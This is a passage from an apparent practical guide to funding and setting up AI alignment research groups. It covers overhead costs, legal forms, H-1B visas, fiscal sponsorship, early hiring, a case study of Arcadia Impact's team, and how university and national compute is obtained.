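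The best-known measurement of the shortfall is *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016) by Jeri Eckhart-Queenan, Michael Etzel and Sridhar Prasad of the consultancy Bridgespan. They examined the accounts of 20 nonprofits and found indirect costs between 21% and 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. Most foundations paid about 15%. On the reference project, a 40% rate means $400,000 of indirect costs, of which a grant paying 15% would cover $150,000. The sample was not random, and Bridgespan defines indirect costs more broadly than the management column of a tax return does, so the 40% should not be read as typical for an alignment nonprofit. The range is perhaps more useful than the median, because no flat rate could suit all 20 nonprofits.

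Some funders have accepted that their overhead rates don't cover administrative costs. In a 2015 statement quoted by the University of California, Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, called the usual budgets an "overhead fiction". He admitted that Ford's 10% overhead rate on project grants did not cover the cost of administering them, and doubled it to 20%. Walker also described a local government that gave extra points to bidders with lower overhead and paid the winners 5% for overhead. The preference for low overhead in the proposed federal grant rules could reward the same kind of bid.

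### The worry about waste

Donors still have reasons to care about overhead. General support makes it hard to trace what a particular gift bought, and an organization with plenty of unrestricted money can add managers, a nicer office or higher salaries without asking anyone. CharityWatch, a watchdog group, objects in particular to the argument that high overhead is fine if it lets a charity cure cancer. Most charities with high overhead will not have such an exceptional success.

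OUR Rescue, an anti-trafficking charity, left certain legal costs out of its functional expenses on the grounds that they came from extraordinary litigation unrelated to its mission. CharityWatch argues that this removed millions of dollars of overhead from the ratios donors rely on. The case supports CharityWatch's distrust of reported figures, but it is also a reason not to trust a low ratio, since a charity under pressure to report one can do so by reclassifying costs.

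A strict overhead limit on a project grant protects only that grant, and any waste continues at other donors' expense. A funder can learn more by asking for the whole organization's budget and two or three years of returns, and then asking about the changes. MIRI's 67% rise in management costs may have an ordinary explanation, but a donor of general support should ask about a change like that.

### Why size matters, up to a point

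Someone has to run payroll whether an organization has three researchers or ten. Suppose one operations employee costs $120,000 a year, including benefits and taxes. That is $40,000 per researcher with three researchers and $12,000 with ten. If the reference project, with about four people, were an organization's only work, this expense would equal 12% of its direct costs, compared with 4% if the organization ran three such projects.

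The decline doesn't continue smoothly, because operations staff are hired one whole person at a time. If one can support ten researchers, an eleventh researcher requires a second operations hire, which raises the cost per researcher from $12,000 to almost $22,000. The cost falls back to $12,000 only when there are 20 researchers.

One operations employee for every ten researchers may also be optimistic. In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff and seven people in operations. At $120,000 each, the seven would cost $33,600 per technical employee, not far below the figure for an organization with three researchers. They also support METR's leadership and policy staff, so the cost per person supported is lower. But larger organizations tend to take on work that small ones postpone, such as formal recruiting, visa applications and better security. This may be why the rate does not fall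 with size in the four returns. Redwood, the smallest, has the lowest rate, and MIRI's is about twice that of the slightly larger FAR.AI.

### Adding one more project

A nonprofit that already has operations staff can often administer the reference project for much less than its average overhead rate. The project adds four people to the payroll and one grant for the accountant to track, and insurance and software cost a little more. Redwood spent $41,252 on accounting, legal services and insurance in 2024. If administering one more project costs half that much, the extra spending is about $20,000, or 2% of the project's direct costs.

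That holds as long as the operations staff have spare time and the office has free desks. When either runs out, the cost jumps. The table uses $120,000 for a new operations employee and $14,500 a year for each of four desks, based on MIRI's rent and occupancy costs per employee in 2024. The last column compares the result with the $100,000 provided by a grant that pays 10% overhead.

| What the nonprofit has to add | Extra cost | Percentage of direct costs | Overhead payment minus extra cost |
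|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fees, insurance and software only | $20,000 | 2.0% | $80,000 |
| The same, plus office space | $78,000 | 7.8% | $22,000 |
| The same, plus an operations employee | $140,000 | 14.0% | −$40,000 |
| All of these | $198,000 | 19.8% | −$98,000 |

So 10% may be more than enough for one project and too little for another at the same nonprofit in the same year. The $80,000 left over in the first row isn't necessarily a windfall, because the nonprofit also has to pay for its existing staff and office, which earlier grants may have underfunded.

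When an eleventh project requires a new administrative hire, who should pay the salary is negotiable. That project can fairly object to paying all of it, because the new employee will also work for later projects. If three projects eventually share the $120,000 salary, each owes $40,000. But the nonprofit has to pay the full amount in the first year, before the other two projects exist, and a one-year grant doesn't guarantee that they ever will. General support is well suited to covering that gap. Without it, the nonprofit can pay an outside bookkeeper for a few hours a week or delay the hire, in which case researchers usually end up doing some of the paperwork.

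## Setting up a new organization and making its first hires

A founder who sets up an organization for a single project can't share payroll or an accountant with other projects, and has to set everything up before the first researcher can start. The official fees are tiny compared with the budget of a $1,000,000 project. Delay is a bigger problem, because several steps can't begin until an earlier one is finished, and a researcher with another job offer may take it in the meantime.

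### Choosing a legal form

A US charity starts as a nonprofit corporation under the law of one state, then applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for recognition as tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Nobody owns it, donors can deduct their gifts, and foundations can fund it with little extra paperwork.

A public benefit corporation is a business whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. It can raise money from investors, which suits a group that expects to sell software or safety testing. But its donors get no tax deduction, and a private foundation that gives it a grant has to supervise the spending more closely.

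In England and Wales, founders of a charity mostly choose between two forms. A charitable company registers with Companies House and then with the Charity Commission. A charitable incorporated organisation (CIO) deals only with the Commission, so it has less paperwork later. But a CIO doesn't legally exist until the Commission registers it, so nobody can sign a lease or an employment contract in its name before then. A company can sign both within days, while its application for charity status is still pending.

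| Legal form | Where founders register | Official fees | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charity | A state, then the IRS | State fee, often under $200, plus $600 for the full IRS application | Days for the corporation, often six months or more for the exemption |
| US public benefit corporation | A state | State fee, often under $200 | Days |
| UK charitable company | Companies House, then the Charity Commission | £100 online, then nothing | Days for the company, often several months for charity status |
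| UK CIO | Charity Commission | None | Often several months before it exists |

Fees and waiting times change, so founders should check them on the day they apply. A lawyer's help can easily cost more than every fee in the table.

### From incorporation to the first payday

In the US, founders file articles of incorporation with the state, appoint the first directors and adopt bylaws, the rules for how the board makes decisions. They then get an employer identification number from the IRS, which is free and usually takes minutes online. A bank will ask for all of these before it opens an account, which the organization needs to run payroll. The organization also has to register as an employer in each state where its staff work, so a remote team of four may have to register in four states. Nearly every state requires employers to carry insurance for workplace injuries, and directors often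 want a policy that covers claims against them personally.

The tax application can go ahead at the same time. An organization the size of the reference project has to file the full Form 1023, because the shorter Form 1023-EZ, which costs $275, is only for organizations that expect to take in $50,000 a year or less. If the founders apply within 27 months of incorporating, the exemption normally reaches back to the day they incorporated, but many foundations won't pay a grant until they see the IRS letter confirming the exemption. The IRS can take an application out of turn if the applicant would otherwise lose a grant it needs to keep operating, so a written offer from a funder may shorten the wait.

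After the letter arrives, the IRS can take another one to two months to add a new charity to its public register, according to *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, an account of how one project left the charity that hosted it. Some suppliers of discounted software check that register, so the organization may pay full price until it is listed.

Founders often leave the board until last, although many states require at least three directors. According to *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, the founder of Formation Research, a small organization that studies AI systems with hidden loyalties, began with a short document asking people to act as unofficial trustees. They would attend hour-long quarterly meetings and occasionally review a document. When the organization needed legal trustees, some of the same people agreed to serve.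 The unofficial arrangement had let both sides learn whether they worked well together before anyone took on legal duties.

### Hiring researchers from abroad

Many alignment researchers need a visa, which gives universities a clear advantage over new US organizations in hiring them. The main US visa for skilled professionals is the H-1B, which the employer has to petition for. Congress limits new H-1Bs to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees, and the government holds a lottery when employers want more. Higher education institutions, certain nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit or governmental research organizations are exempt from the limit and the lottery, according to the law firm Seyfarth (2026).

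Employers register for the lottery in March, and a successful candidate can start in October. A founder who finds the right person in April has to wait until the following March to enter. If the entry wins, the person can start that October, about 18 months after the founder found them. Employers exempt from the lottery can petition at any time of year.

A new research nonprofit can qualify for the exemption, but generally only after the IRS has recognized its tax status, so the visa has to wait for the tax application. The organization also has to show that research is one of its fundamental activities, which should be easy for a team running experiments and harder for one that mainly trains people or makes grants. A public benefit corporation doesn't qualify in its own right, but it may be able to hire a researcher outside the lottery if that person spends at least half their working time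 at a university, on work that serves the university's purposes.

Exemption from the annual H-1B limit could soon save an employer more than $100,000 per hire. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the limit, on top of existing fees. Universities and nonprofit research organizations would not pay it, but Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that a nonprofit would still have to pay unless it belongs to an exempt category. The fee for one hire would use up 17% of the reference project's $600,000 staff budget.

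This proposal is separate from the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas that President Trump imposed by proclamation in September 2025. The two rest on different legal authority, and the earlier fee did not exempt universities as a class, according to the American Institute of Physics. A federal judge struck down the earlier fee in June 2026 after 20 states sued (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to put that ruling on hold (Reuters, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

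In September, the president nevertheless extended the fee to 21 September 2027, according to *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes this as renewing a fee that the courts had blocked. If the government wins its appeal, universities and research nonprofits could owe the $100,000 too.

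Public comments on the newer fee closed on 24 September 2026, and no employer owes it unless the department issues a final rule. A founder who plans to hire through the March 2027 lottery should check whether the department has issued that rule before making an offer. Researchers with a strong record may qualify for an O-1 visa, which has no lottery, though assembling the evidence takes time.

The UK has no lottery for skilled worker visas. An employer needs a license from the Home Office before it can sponsor anyone, and a decision commonly takes up to about eight weeks. An existing charity may already have a license.

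### Starting inside another charity

A project can skip most of these steps by starting under a fiscal sponsor. Under Model A, the fullest version, the team can hire and receive grants almost as soon as both sides sign, because the sponsor already has a tax exemption, a bank account and payroll. The sponsor also owns the project's assets, which usually include its code, data and name unless the agreement says otherwise.

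The sponsor is also the employer for visa purposes. A sponsor that runs its own research program may have a good claim to exemption from the H-1B lottery. The claim is weaker if the sponsor mostly administers other people's projects, so a team with a foreign researcher should ask about the exemption before signing.

Sponsors known to AI safety groups often charge 6% to 10% of a project's income, and sometimes more. On the reference project, the fee would be $63,830 at 6% and $111,111 at 10%. The lower fee is about half the $120,000 assumed earlier for one operations employee, so sponsorship looks cheap for a team of four. But some sponsors charge separately for recruiting, personnel support or events, and a team that needs these should compare total charges.

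The sponsor also sets limits, because it is legally responsible for everything its projects do and a lawsuit over one could endanger the rest. It may want to approve contracts, hires and travel, and it may require accounting software that suits the sponsor better than the team. These rules can be a relief to a new group with plenty of other decisions to make, but they may become a nuisance once the group wants to hire quickly.

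A sponsor can also close or change its plans. Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) lists Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship and Effective Ventures as occasional sponsors. Within months, Effective Ventures announced it would spin out all of its projects. In early 2024 the Open Collective Foundation, a US sponsor of several hundred groups, told them it would dissolve by the end of that year, so they had to find another home while continuing their work.

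A founder can reduce this risk by negotiating an original agreement that sets a notice period, lets the project move its remaining money to another charity, and lists what the project takes with it, including code, data, web addresses and accounts. These terms are much easier to get before the sponsor holds any of the project's money.

Founders who want their own organization from the start can hire an operations provider to do the paperwork. *Fiscal sponsorship, ops support, or incubation?*, by two first-time founders of an AI safety nonprofit, compares the options. A provider could register an entity within a couple of weeks and would leave the founders free of a parent charity's policies. An incubator, which trains and supports a group of founders together, would probably be cheapest, but the founders would have to fit its schedule. Two weeks is plausible for registering a corporation,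 but that doesn't include getting the IRS exemption.

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gave the founder of Formation Research a small grant and eight weeks of joint work in a London office. Impact Ops, an operations provider, then helped with fiscal sponsorship, the later spin-out, grant administration and contracts. Legal and administrative work took only about 5% of the founder's time, but the founder needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress and was still recruiting a founding team when the account appeared in 2026. Good legal help saved time, but finding a research direction and people to pursue it took much longer than the paperwork.

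### How long it takes to leave

Sentient Futures, which works on AI and animals, began as a program inside Hive, a nonprofit for animal advocates. It became independent about a year and a half later. Full legal separation came about nine months after the decision to separate, according to *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project*.

Hive deliberately went slowly to avoid pressuring the new team, but the account suggests that three to five months would often be enough. The faster plan allows a month to agree on the transition and tell the people affected. Between months one and three, the new organization sets up its bank account and software and applies for nonprofit status. It changes its website and announces the move between months two and four, and finishes the handover and final payments by month five.

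That estimate is one organization's opinion about how it could have gone faster, and it depends heavily on the tax exemption. According to the account, the shorter time is most likely if the new body already has nonprofit status or gets it quickly. If the IRS takes six months, a five-month separation is possible only if another charity keeps receiving the grants. While the exemption for Sentient Futures was pending, Hive did this, no longer running it as its own program but passing money to the new entity as grants.

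Much of the work was separating shared email, documents, passwords, databases and project software, and calculating how much money belonged to each team. Some funders couldn't tell whether Hive and Sentient Futures were one organization or two, and Hive had added to the confusion by advertising Sentient Futures jobs under its own branding. A project that expects to leave could avoid some of this by having its own email domain and accounts from the first day.

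Hive also found the arrangement harder on the host than expected. Experienced operations staff advised Hive that long-term sponsorship can burden a small charity and leave ownership and accountability unclear. This is a reason to prefer a sponsor whose main business is sponsorship, even if a friendly small charity offers a lower fee.

### Grants that don't pay for starting up

A founder cannot use an Alignment Project grant to cover these costs, because the fund bans spending on set-up. In its cost guidance for the fund, the UK AI Security Institute also excluded contingency money, training, and using the grant to seek further funding. The institute said it excluded training because teams should already have the skills they needed.

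These rules hardly affect a university, which registered long ago, pays for staff training from other budgets and has an office that looks for grants. A new organization with one grant has no other budget. The exclusion of fundraising may be the most awkward rule. The fund expected projects to last four to six months, and the founder of a six-month project has to start looking for the next grant almost immediately. Another donor has to pay for those hours, or the founder works them unpaid.

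The organization may also need to exist legally before it can apply for a grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* shows that the application asked for a Charity Commission or Companies House number and that applicants had to pass a due diligence check. A UK group that was not yet a legal entity therefore had good reason to register at its own expense, without knowing whether it would get a grant.

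An organization needs more cash on hand when its funder pays in arrears, reimbursing money already spent. The institute's separate Challenge Fund originally paid at the end of a project. In 2025 it switched to monthly payments in arrears, which UK AISI said in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* would ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organizations. This is an improvement, but organizations must still cover each month's costs before they are reimbursed.

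Suppose the reference project received $1,120,000, including overhead at 20% of staff costs, and spent it evenly at about $93,000 a month. If the funder paid each month's claim at the end of the following month, the organization would need about $187,000 in the bank to cover its spending before the first payment arrived, and more if it had to pay for computing in advance. If the funder paid only on completion, the organization would have to cover the whole $1,120,000 first.

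A new group can get working capital from an unrestricted gift, a loan, or a host charity willing to use its reserves. A funder that pays in arrears could also make a small advance, or another donor could provide $200,000 and get most of it back at the end. Without working capital, a team can win a grant and still be unable to pay its staff.

### Arcadia Impact's alignment team

*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes one of the few well-documented recent starts. Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit that already ran the AI safety research program LASR Labs, had built an alignment team of eight by June 2026. The team was working closely with the alignment researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

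Arcadia applied to the Alignment Project with a promise to hire researchers who would collaborate with the institute's own. Andrew Draganov, then a LASR participant, joined to help with the application and ended up leading the research. After the institute approved the funding, Arcadia began hiring and applied separately to Coefficient Giving for compute funding. A team funded this way can have money for salaries before it knows how many experiments it can afford.

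Arcadia spent roughly $10,000 on a four-hour work test, paying 50 applicants about $200 each. Each applicant wrote a proposal that identified a gap in AI safety research, described how to approach it and explained how to get the results to people who could use them. The team graded the proposals without knowing who had written them. It chose a written proposal over a programming exercise partly because coding agents now do so much of the programming.

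Draganov found the work test and the references the most informative parts of the hiring process. Interviews mainly helped the team judge whether a person would fit in, and he thought it could have assessed research ability about as well without them. This is useful for a new group to know because interviews take up the time of its most senior people. But the team had been together for only a few months, so it was too early to know how well the hires would perform, and the team couldn't see how the people it turned down would have done.

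During the four months of building the team, Draganov spent a lot of time on contacts that led nowhere, and often couldn't tell beforehand which conversations would be worthwhile. Funders gave useful suggestions because they talk to many senior researchers, though that also biases what they hear. The post and the discussion under it recommend that grant applications include a written reference from a senior person, or at least a list of the people consulted and what they thought of the plan. Erin Robertson, Arcadia's co-director, borrowed practices from LASR to build a good working culture, but said it was too early to claim success.

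The founders warned that parts of their experience might not apply to other groups. They hired seven researchers to start at the same time, which they called highly unusual. Most new organizations add people one or two at a time, so a hiring round with 50 paid tests would be excessive for them.

Arcadia also had advantages that a new organization lacks, including a payroll, a track record and a working relationship with the institute that funded it. Robertson had run LASR for several years and worked part-time at Coefficient Giving, the other funder the team approached. The ban on set-up costs made little difference to Arcadia because it already existed. The case is good evidence that an existing charity can assemble a sizable team within months of winning a grant, but much weaker evidence that two researchers without an organization could do the same.

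The team has since begun to study its own use of AI researchers. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the team's logs, aiming to classify how automated research goes wrong. If agents take over more of the experiments, a new organization may need fewer engineers and more people who can tell whether a result is sound. Arcadia's proposal-writing test seems well suited to finding such people.

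### What goes wrong in the first year

A common mistake among new organizations, whatever their field, is to leave governance vague. Two founders who have agreed on everything may disagree about whether to dismiss someone, accept money from an AI company or publish a risky result, and then discover that neither knows who has the final say. The problem often surfaces when a funder asks who can approve spending and gets two different answers. A one-page list of the main decisions and who makes each would prevent much of this, as would a board whose members don't all depend on the founders for their jobs.

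A new organization can lack basic financial systems for some time before anyone notices. The bank balance may look healthy because nobody has subtracted next month's computing bill or the payroll tax, so the founder can't say how many months of money remain. Staff may also pay for things on their own cards and lose the receipts.

Poor records are especially costly under a grant paid in arrears, because a team could do the work and not be reimbursed. The Alignment Project required a full audit trail for staff time and a receipt or invoice for all travel spending. For a small new organization, it is enough to have an outside bookkeeper compare spending with the budget each month. Founders should also get advice before treating a full-time researcher as a contractor, because the tax authorities may disagree and demand back taxes and penalties.

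Hiring in the wrong order is a harder mistake to recognize. Researchers usually run research organizations, and when they have money they naturally hire other researchers. The founder then has to arrange visas, chase invoices and order laptops. The sign of this mistake is a research lead who hasn't run an experiment for weeks. At Arcadia, Draganov's job grew with the amount of work, and he was also the program manager when the team advertised for a permanent one and for a communications and operations associate. Arcadia could hire the researchers first because its other staff already ran the organization.

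For a team of about four, a full-time operations hire is expensive per researcher, and part-time specialists are often a better start. Instead of one employee working 2,000 hours a year, the organization could hire an accountant, a lawyer, a recruiter and a personnel adviser for 500 hours each. Few people are good at all four jobs. But someone has to coordinate the specialists, and in a new organization that is usually the founder.

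A bad hire does more harm in a small team, so founders may wait for a perfect candidate, which can also be a mistake. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* with experience in regulated finance argues that leaving a position open is often the bigger risk, and that consistent hiring and good performance management can limit the damage from hiring mistakes. This advice applies somewhat less to new nonprofits, because finance companies can recover from a bad hire more easily.

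SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, tries to have candidates in mind before a position opens. *Building a high talent density organization* recommends asking well-connected people for names in conversation, because they rarely stop to think when asked by email. Asking who is best at a particular skill works better than asking for excellent people. SaferAI also keeps a list of people it would like to hire someday, which costs almost nothing and would suit a founder who is still waiting for a grant.

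### Whether the field needs more organizations

Starting an organization makes most sense if it employs people who otherwise couldn't do alignment work. Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that there were many such people. Apollo's own hiring round had drawn far more good applicants than it could employ, and other groups and training programs were turning away people he considered able. He accepted that joining an existing organization is normally wiser than founding one, but he thought the existing groups were growing too slowly to take these people on.

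Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between two and twenty times as many suitable people as places. The low figure was for people who could contribute within about a month, and the high figure was for people who might need half a year and decent mentoring. He said that he had no solid method for the estimate and that he was biased as a founder.

The argument also depends on little being lost when a new organization fails. If one closes after a year, its staff have gained experience and can apply elsewhere, and many of them would not otherwise have been doing safety research. Hobbhahn proposed that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year. The reference project has about four people and costs $250,000 per person.

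The main objection is that there are enough able applicants but too few people who can choose good problems for them, review their work and manage them. Hobbhahn replied that research leadership can be learned, that a new group can begin by extending other people's work, and that many experienced mentors are in jobs where they teach few newcomers. Even if all of this is true, a new group may spend much of its first grant learning to manage. Another commenter had favored expanding the existing organizations but came to doubt it after talking to people who worked there, because larger groups were harder to coordinate and slower to change direction.

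Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants, replied that funding new organizations often led to complications that academic grants did not. Founders, particularly young ones, faced a higher bar than if they had sought funding for a doctorate or a career change. Two years later, Open Philanthropy still warned of a higher bar in its call for proposals, so a temporary staff shortage was not the only reason for it.

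Several things have since changed. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists incubators that now help new groups, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures. It was written in late 2025 by a founder who helps run MATS, a training program for safety researchers. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that has a full-time team.

Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, applications would increase almost sixfold and the number of researchers would about double. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

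These figures fit Hobbhahn's argument but don't prove it, because the number of applications doesn't show how many applicants are able. In the comments, one critic argued that a growing, better-paid field attracts people who are good at passing its tests but care less about its purpose, and that by the end of a recent MATS program, half the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The author rejected that claim and pointed to rising ratings from mentors. They disagreed partly about what makes a good participant. The critic wanted people who understand the strategic problem, while many mentors mainly wanted people who could run experiments well.

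AI agents complicate the argument further. Hobbhahn counted only people, at a time when running more experiments required more engineers. The MATS author now expects AI to take over some of the work of researchers who run experiments, and thinks mentors may start to value strategic judgment more. If so, the shortage of good research leaders will matter more than the surplus of applicants, and dividing those leaders among many small organizations will be harder to justify.

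Even if the field needs many more places, they don't all have to be in new legal entities. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post wanted new teams to form under existing organizations, with the parent's leadership fully in charge, arguing that separate groups raise the chances of leaks, conflict and accidental progress on dangerous capabilities. Such teams would lose some of the independence Hobbhahn valued, including the freedom to pursue a research plan the parent doesn't share. Arcadia's team, which is close to this model, created eight positions without a new registration, tax application or board.

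## Getting compute at a university

A university team can often run its first experiments on computers the university already owns, at little or no charge to the grant. Alignment research ranges from work that needs no GPUs to work that needs more GPUs than most campuses can offer one group.

### What different experiments need

In the least demanding experiments, a team sends questions to a commercial model through its developer's interface and analyzes the answers. The team might test whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. The developer runs the model on its own chips and charges by the amount of text, so the team needs only a budget and a laptop. But the team can't see the model's internal calculations and can retrain the model only in ways the developer permits.

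Interpretability research, which studies those internal calculations, therefore mostly uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The GPUs need enough memory to hold those parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes (GB) and fits on one good desktop card. A model with 70 billion takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two data center GPUs with 80 GB each. The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters and would need 13 such GPUs even at one byte per parameter. A server normally holds eight, so the team would need two servers with a fast connection between them.

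Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, takes more memory than running it because the software also has to track how each parameter is changing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers often train only a small set of added parameters, and one GPU may then be enough.

Training a model from scratch takes the most computing. Alignment researchers do it to find out how a behavior arises during training, or whether leaving certain material out of the training data prevents it. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long this would take on equipment that academics might have. They timed a few training steps and used the result to calculate the time for a full run. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of open language models, on Nvidia's A100 and the faster H100.

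| Parameters | Days on four A100s | Days on eight A100s | Days on eight H100s | GPU-hours on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 1 | 192 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 | 768 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 | 2,880 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 | 6,144 |

Each figure is for one run, and a controlled comparison needs at least two runs. The figures also assume well-chosen settings. With ordinary settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18, so a good engineer can save a group more computing than a modest grant would buy. Universities are often short of such engineers. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that large clusters need dedicated staff, while doctoral students tend to work alone or in small teams.

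Most published work uses much less compute than training a model from scratch. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Only the papers about training from scratch, 13% of the total, used significantly more than the others. The study also surveyed 229 authors, whose projects had a median of four contributors and took about four months.

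A team that budgets for four GPUs on this evidence will probably run short. Only about one in six papers reported how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with what the author told them for 140 papers, and found that 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, while 15% had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments that were not included in the paper.

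Hardware has also improved faster than the number of GPUs suggests. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among those that reported their equipment fully, the median setup in 2025 had the theoretical speed of about four A100s, almost 14 times that of 2020. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more. Papers on AI agents and on models that write code tended to use more powerful equipment, and much alignment research now studies such systems.

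### What academics have, and whether it holds them back

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked academics what compute they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, and better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest generation. Few could rent more GPUs in the cloud, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

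Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. For 41%, the cluster couldn't run one job across several servers, which rules out the largest open-weight models.

The survey drew only 50 respondents, from 35 institutions, through social media and academic chat groups. People annoyed about their computing resources may have been more likely to reply. Still, Hao and colleagues also arrived at four GPUs by a different method, using published papers.

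Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing power. But well-equipped institutions also have famous researchers and large networks, so it is hard to tell how much the hardware contributes to citations.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences. Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers each year had 84% to 90% of the computing power but received 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as year and topic, papers with ten times the computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. The study measured computing power by the speed of the largest setup a paper reported, regardless of how long the team used it, so it could have missed an effect of total computing.

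AI researchers may worry less about compute than policymakers expect. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the US and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. Academic and industry researchers differed little, but those who already used a lot of compute wanted more.

Two of the survey's researchers suggested in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), that academics without much compute had few complaints because they had already chosen subfields and projects that needed little. The survey also drew most of its academics from people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals, so it left out anyone who gave up for lack of GPUs.

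If that explanation is right, a funder can't learn much about their own project from the Georgetown survey. A professor choosing what to study next can pick something that runs on four GPUs, but a funder who wants a particular experiment on a trillion-parameter model needs enough compute for that experiment. The finding about talent is still useful, because more GPUs won't help a team that has nobody to run them well.

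### Campus clusters

On a campus cluster, researchers submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software decides where and when each job runs. University staff and students can normally get an account within days. The queue suits jobs that run unattended overnight, but it is awkward for experiments in which a researcher or an AI agent has to work with a model throughout the day.

Many universities give better access to shared computing to groups that pay for it. At Wichita State University, a group can add its own servers to the cluster and get first use of them (*BeoShock HPC Buy-In Program*). Other people's jobs run on those servers when the group is idle and pause when it returns. The University of Manchester restricts much of its main cluster to groups or schools that have contributed funds, with limited free use for others (*Evaluation and Pump Priming*). The University of Birmingham has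 a free service and lets researchers include the cost of priority access in a grant application (*Support Writing Grant Applications*).

A few universities have far more compute than the surveys suggest. Carnegie Mellon reserves 37 servers with eight GPUs each, 296 GPUs in all, from Google Cloud (Carnegie Mellon University's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, planned its cluster for projects that use hundreds of GPUs at once. It also promised a team of research software engineers (Kempner Institute, 2024), which may be as useful to a small alignment group as the GPUs. In Switzerland, a national initiative was soon to provide 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues in 2024.

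A professor at a well-equipped university may not be able to use all of its compute. A large cluster may belong to one institute, which may give priority to its own members and approved projects. It helps for a funder to ask the professor how many GPUs the group had last month and how long its jobs waited.

### National computers in the United States

US researchers can apply for free time on publicly funded computers through two main programs. ACCESS, which the NSF funds, covers research in any field. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is for projects with an AI component, and its priorities include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, so an alignment proposal should fit well.

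ACCESS has four tiers, and larger requests require more paperwork. Explore requires only an abstract, Discover a one-page description and Accelerate three to five pages. ACCESS typically decides on all three within two weeks. Each of the three has a fixed credit limit. Researchers exchange credits for time on a particular machine if its operator agrees. They get up to half the credits at first and can request the rest with a progress report.

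Maximize, the top ACCESS tier, has no upper limit, but reviewers consider requests only twice a year. In 2026, researchers who applied between 15 June and 31 July could start on 1 October, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*. The previous window ran from 15 December to 31 January, with a 1 April start.

A team applying for a NAIRR research allocation writes up to three pages and calculates how much computing it needs. Reviewers meet about once a month, and successful applicants hear within three months, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 presentation by Dahan, Michael and colleagues. Setting up the account takes another one to three weeks. The program also offers start-up projects, which run for up to three months on a single system and are reviewed within two weeks.

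Suppose a team applied on 7 December 2026. The table assumes that Maximize keeps last winter's dates.

| Allocation | Expected decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore, Discover or Accelerate | By 21 December | The team exchanges credits for time on a machine |
| NAIRR start-up project | By 21 December | Up to three months on one system |
| NAIRR research allocation | By mid-March 2027 | One to three weeks of setup, then use within 12 months |
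| ACCESS Maximize | Before 1 April 2027 | Computing can start on 1 April |

A new project can't easily avoid the longer NAIRR wait by applying before it has hired anyone, because the program seeks applicants who can start at once and have experience at a similar scale. A better plan is to get a start-up project or a small ACCESS allocation first, measure what the team's experiments use, and put those figures in the larger request.

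The NAIRR machines are large by campus standards. In January 2026, the list included one system in Illinois with 456 H100s and one in Texas with 608 chips that each combine an H100 with a CPU. But researchers across the country share these machines, and reviewers may cut a request or move it to another machine. A project that needs 100 GPUs continuously for months could have trouble getting them.

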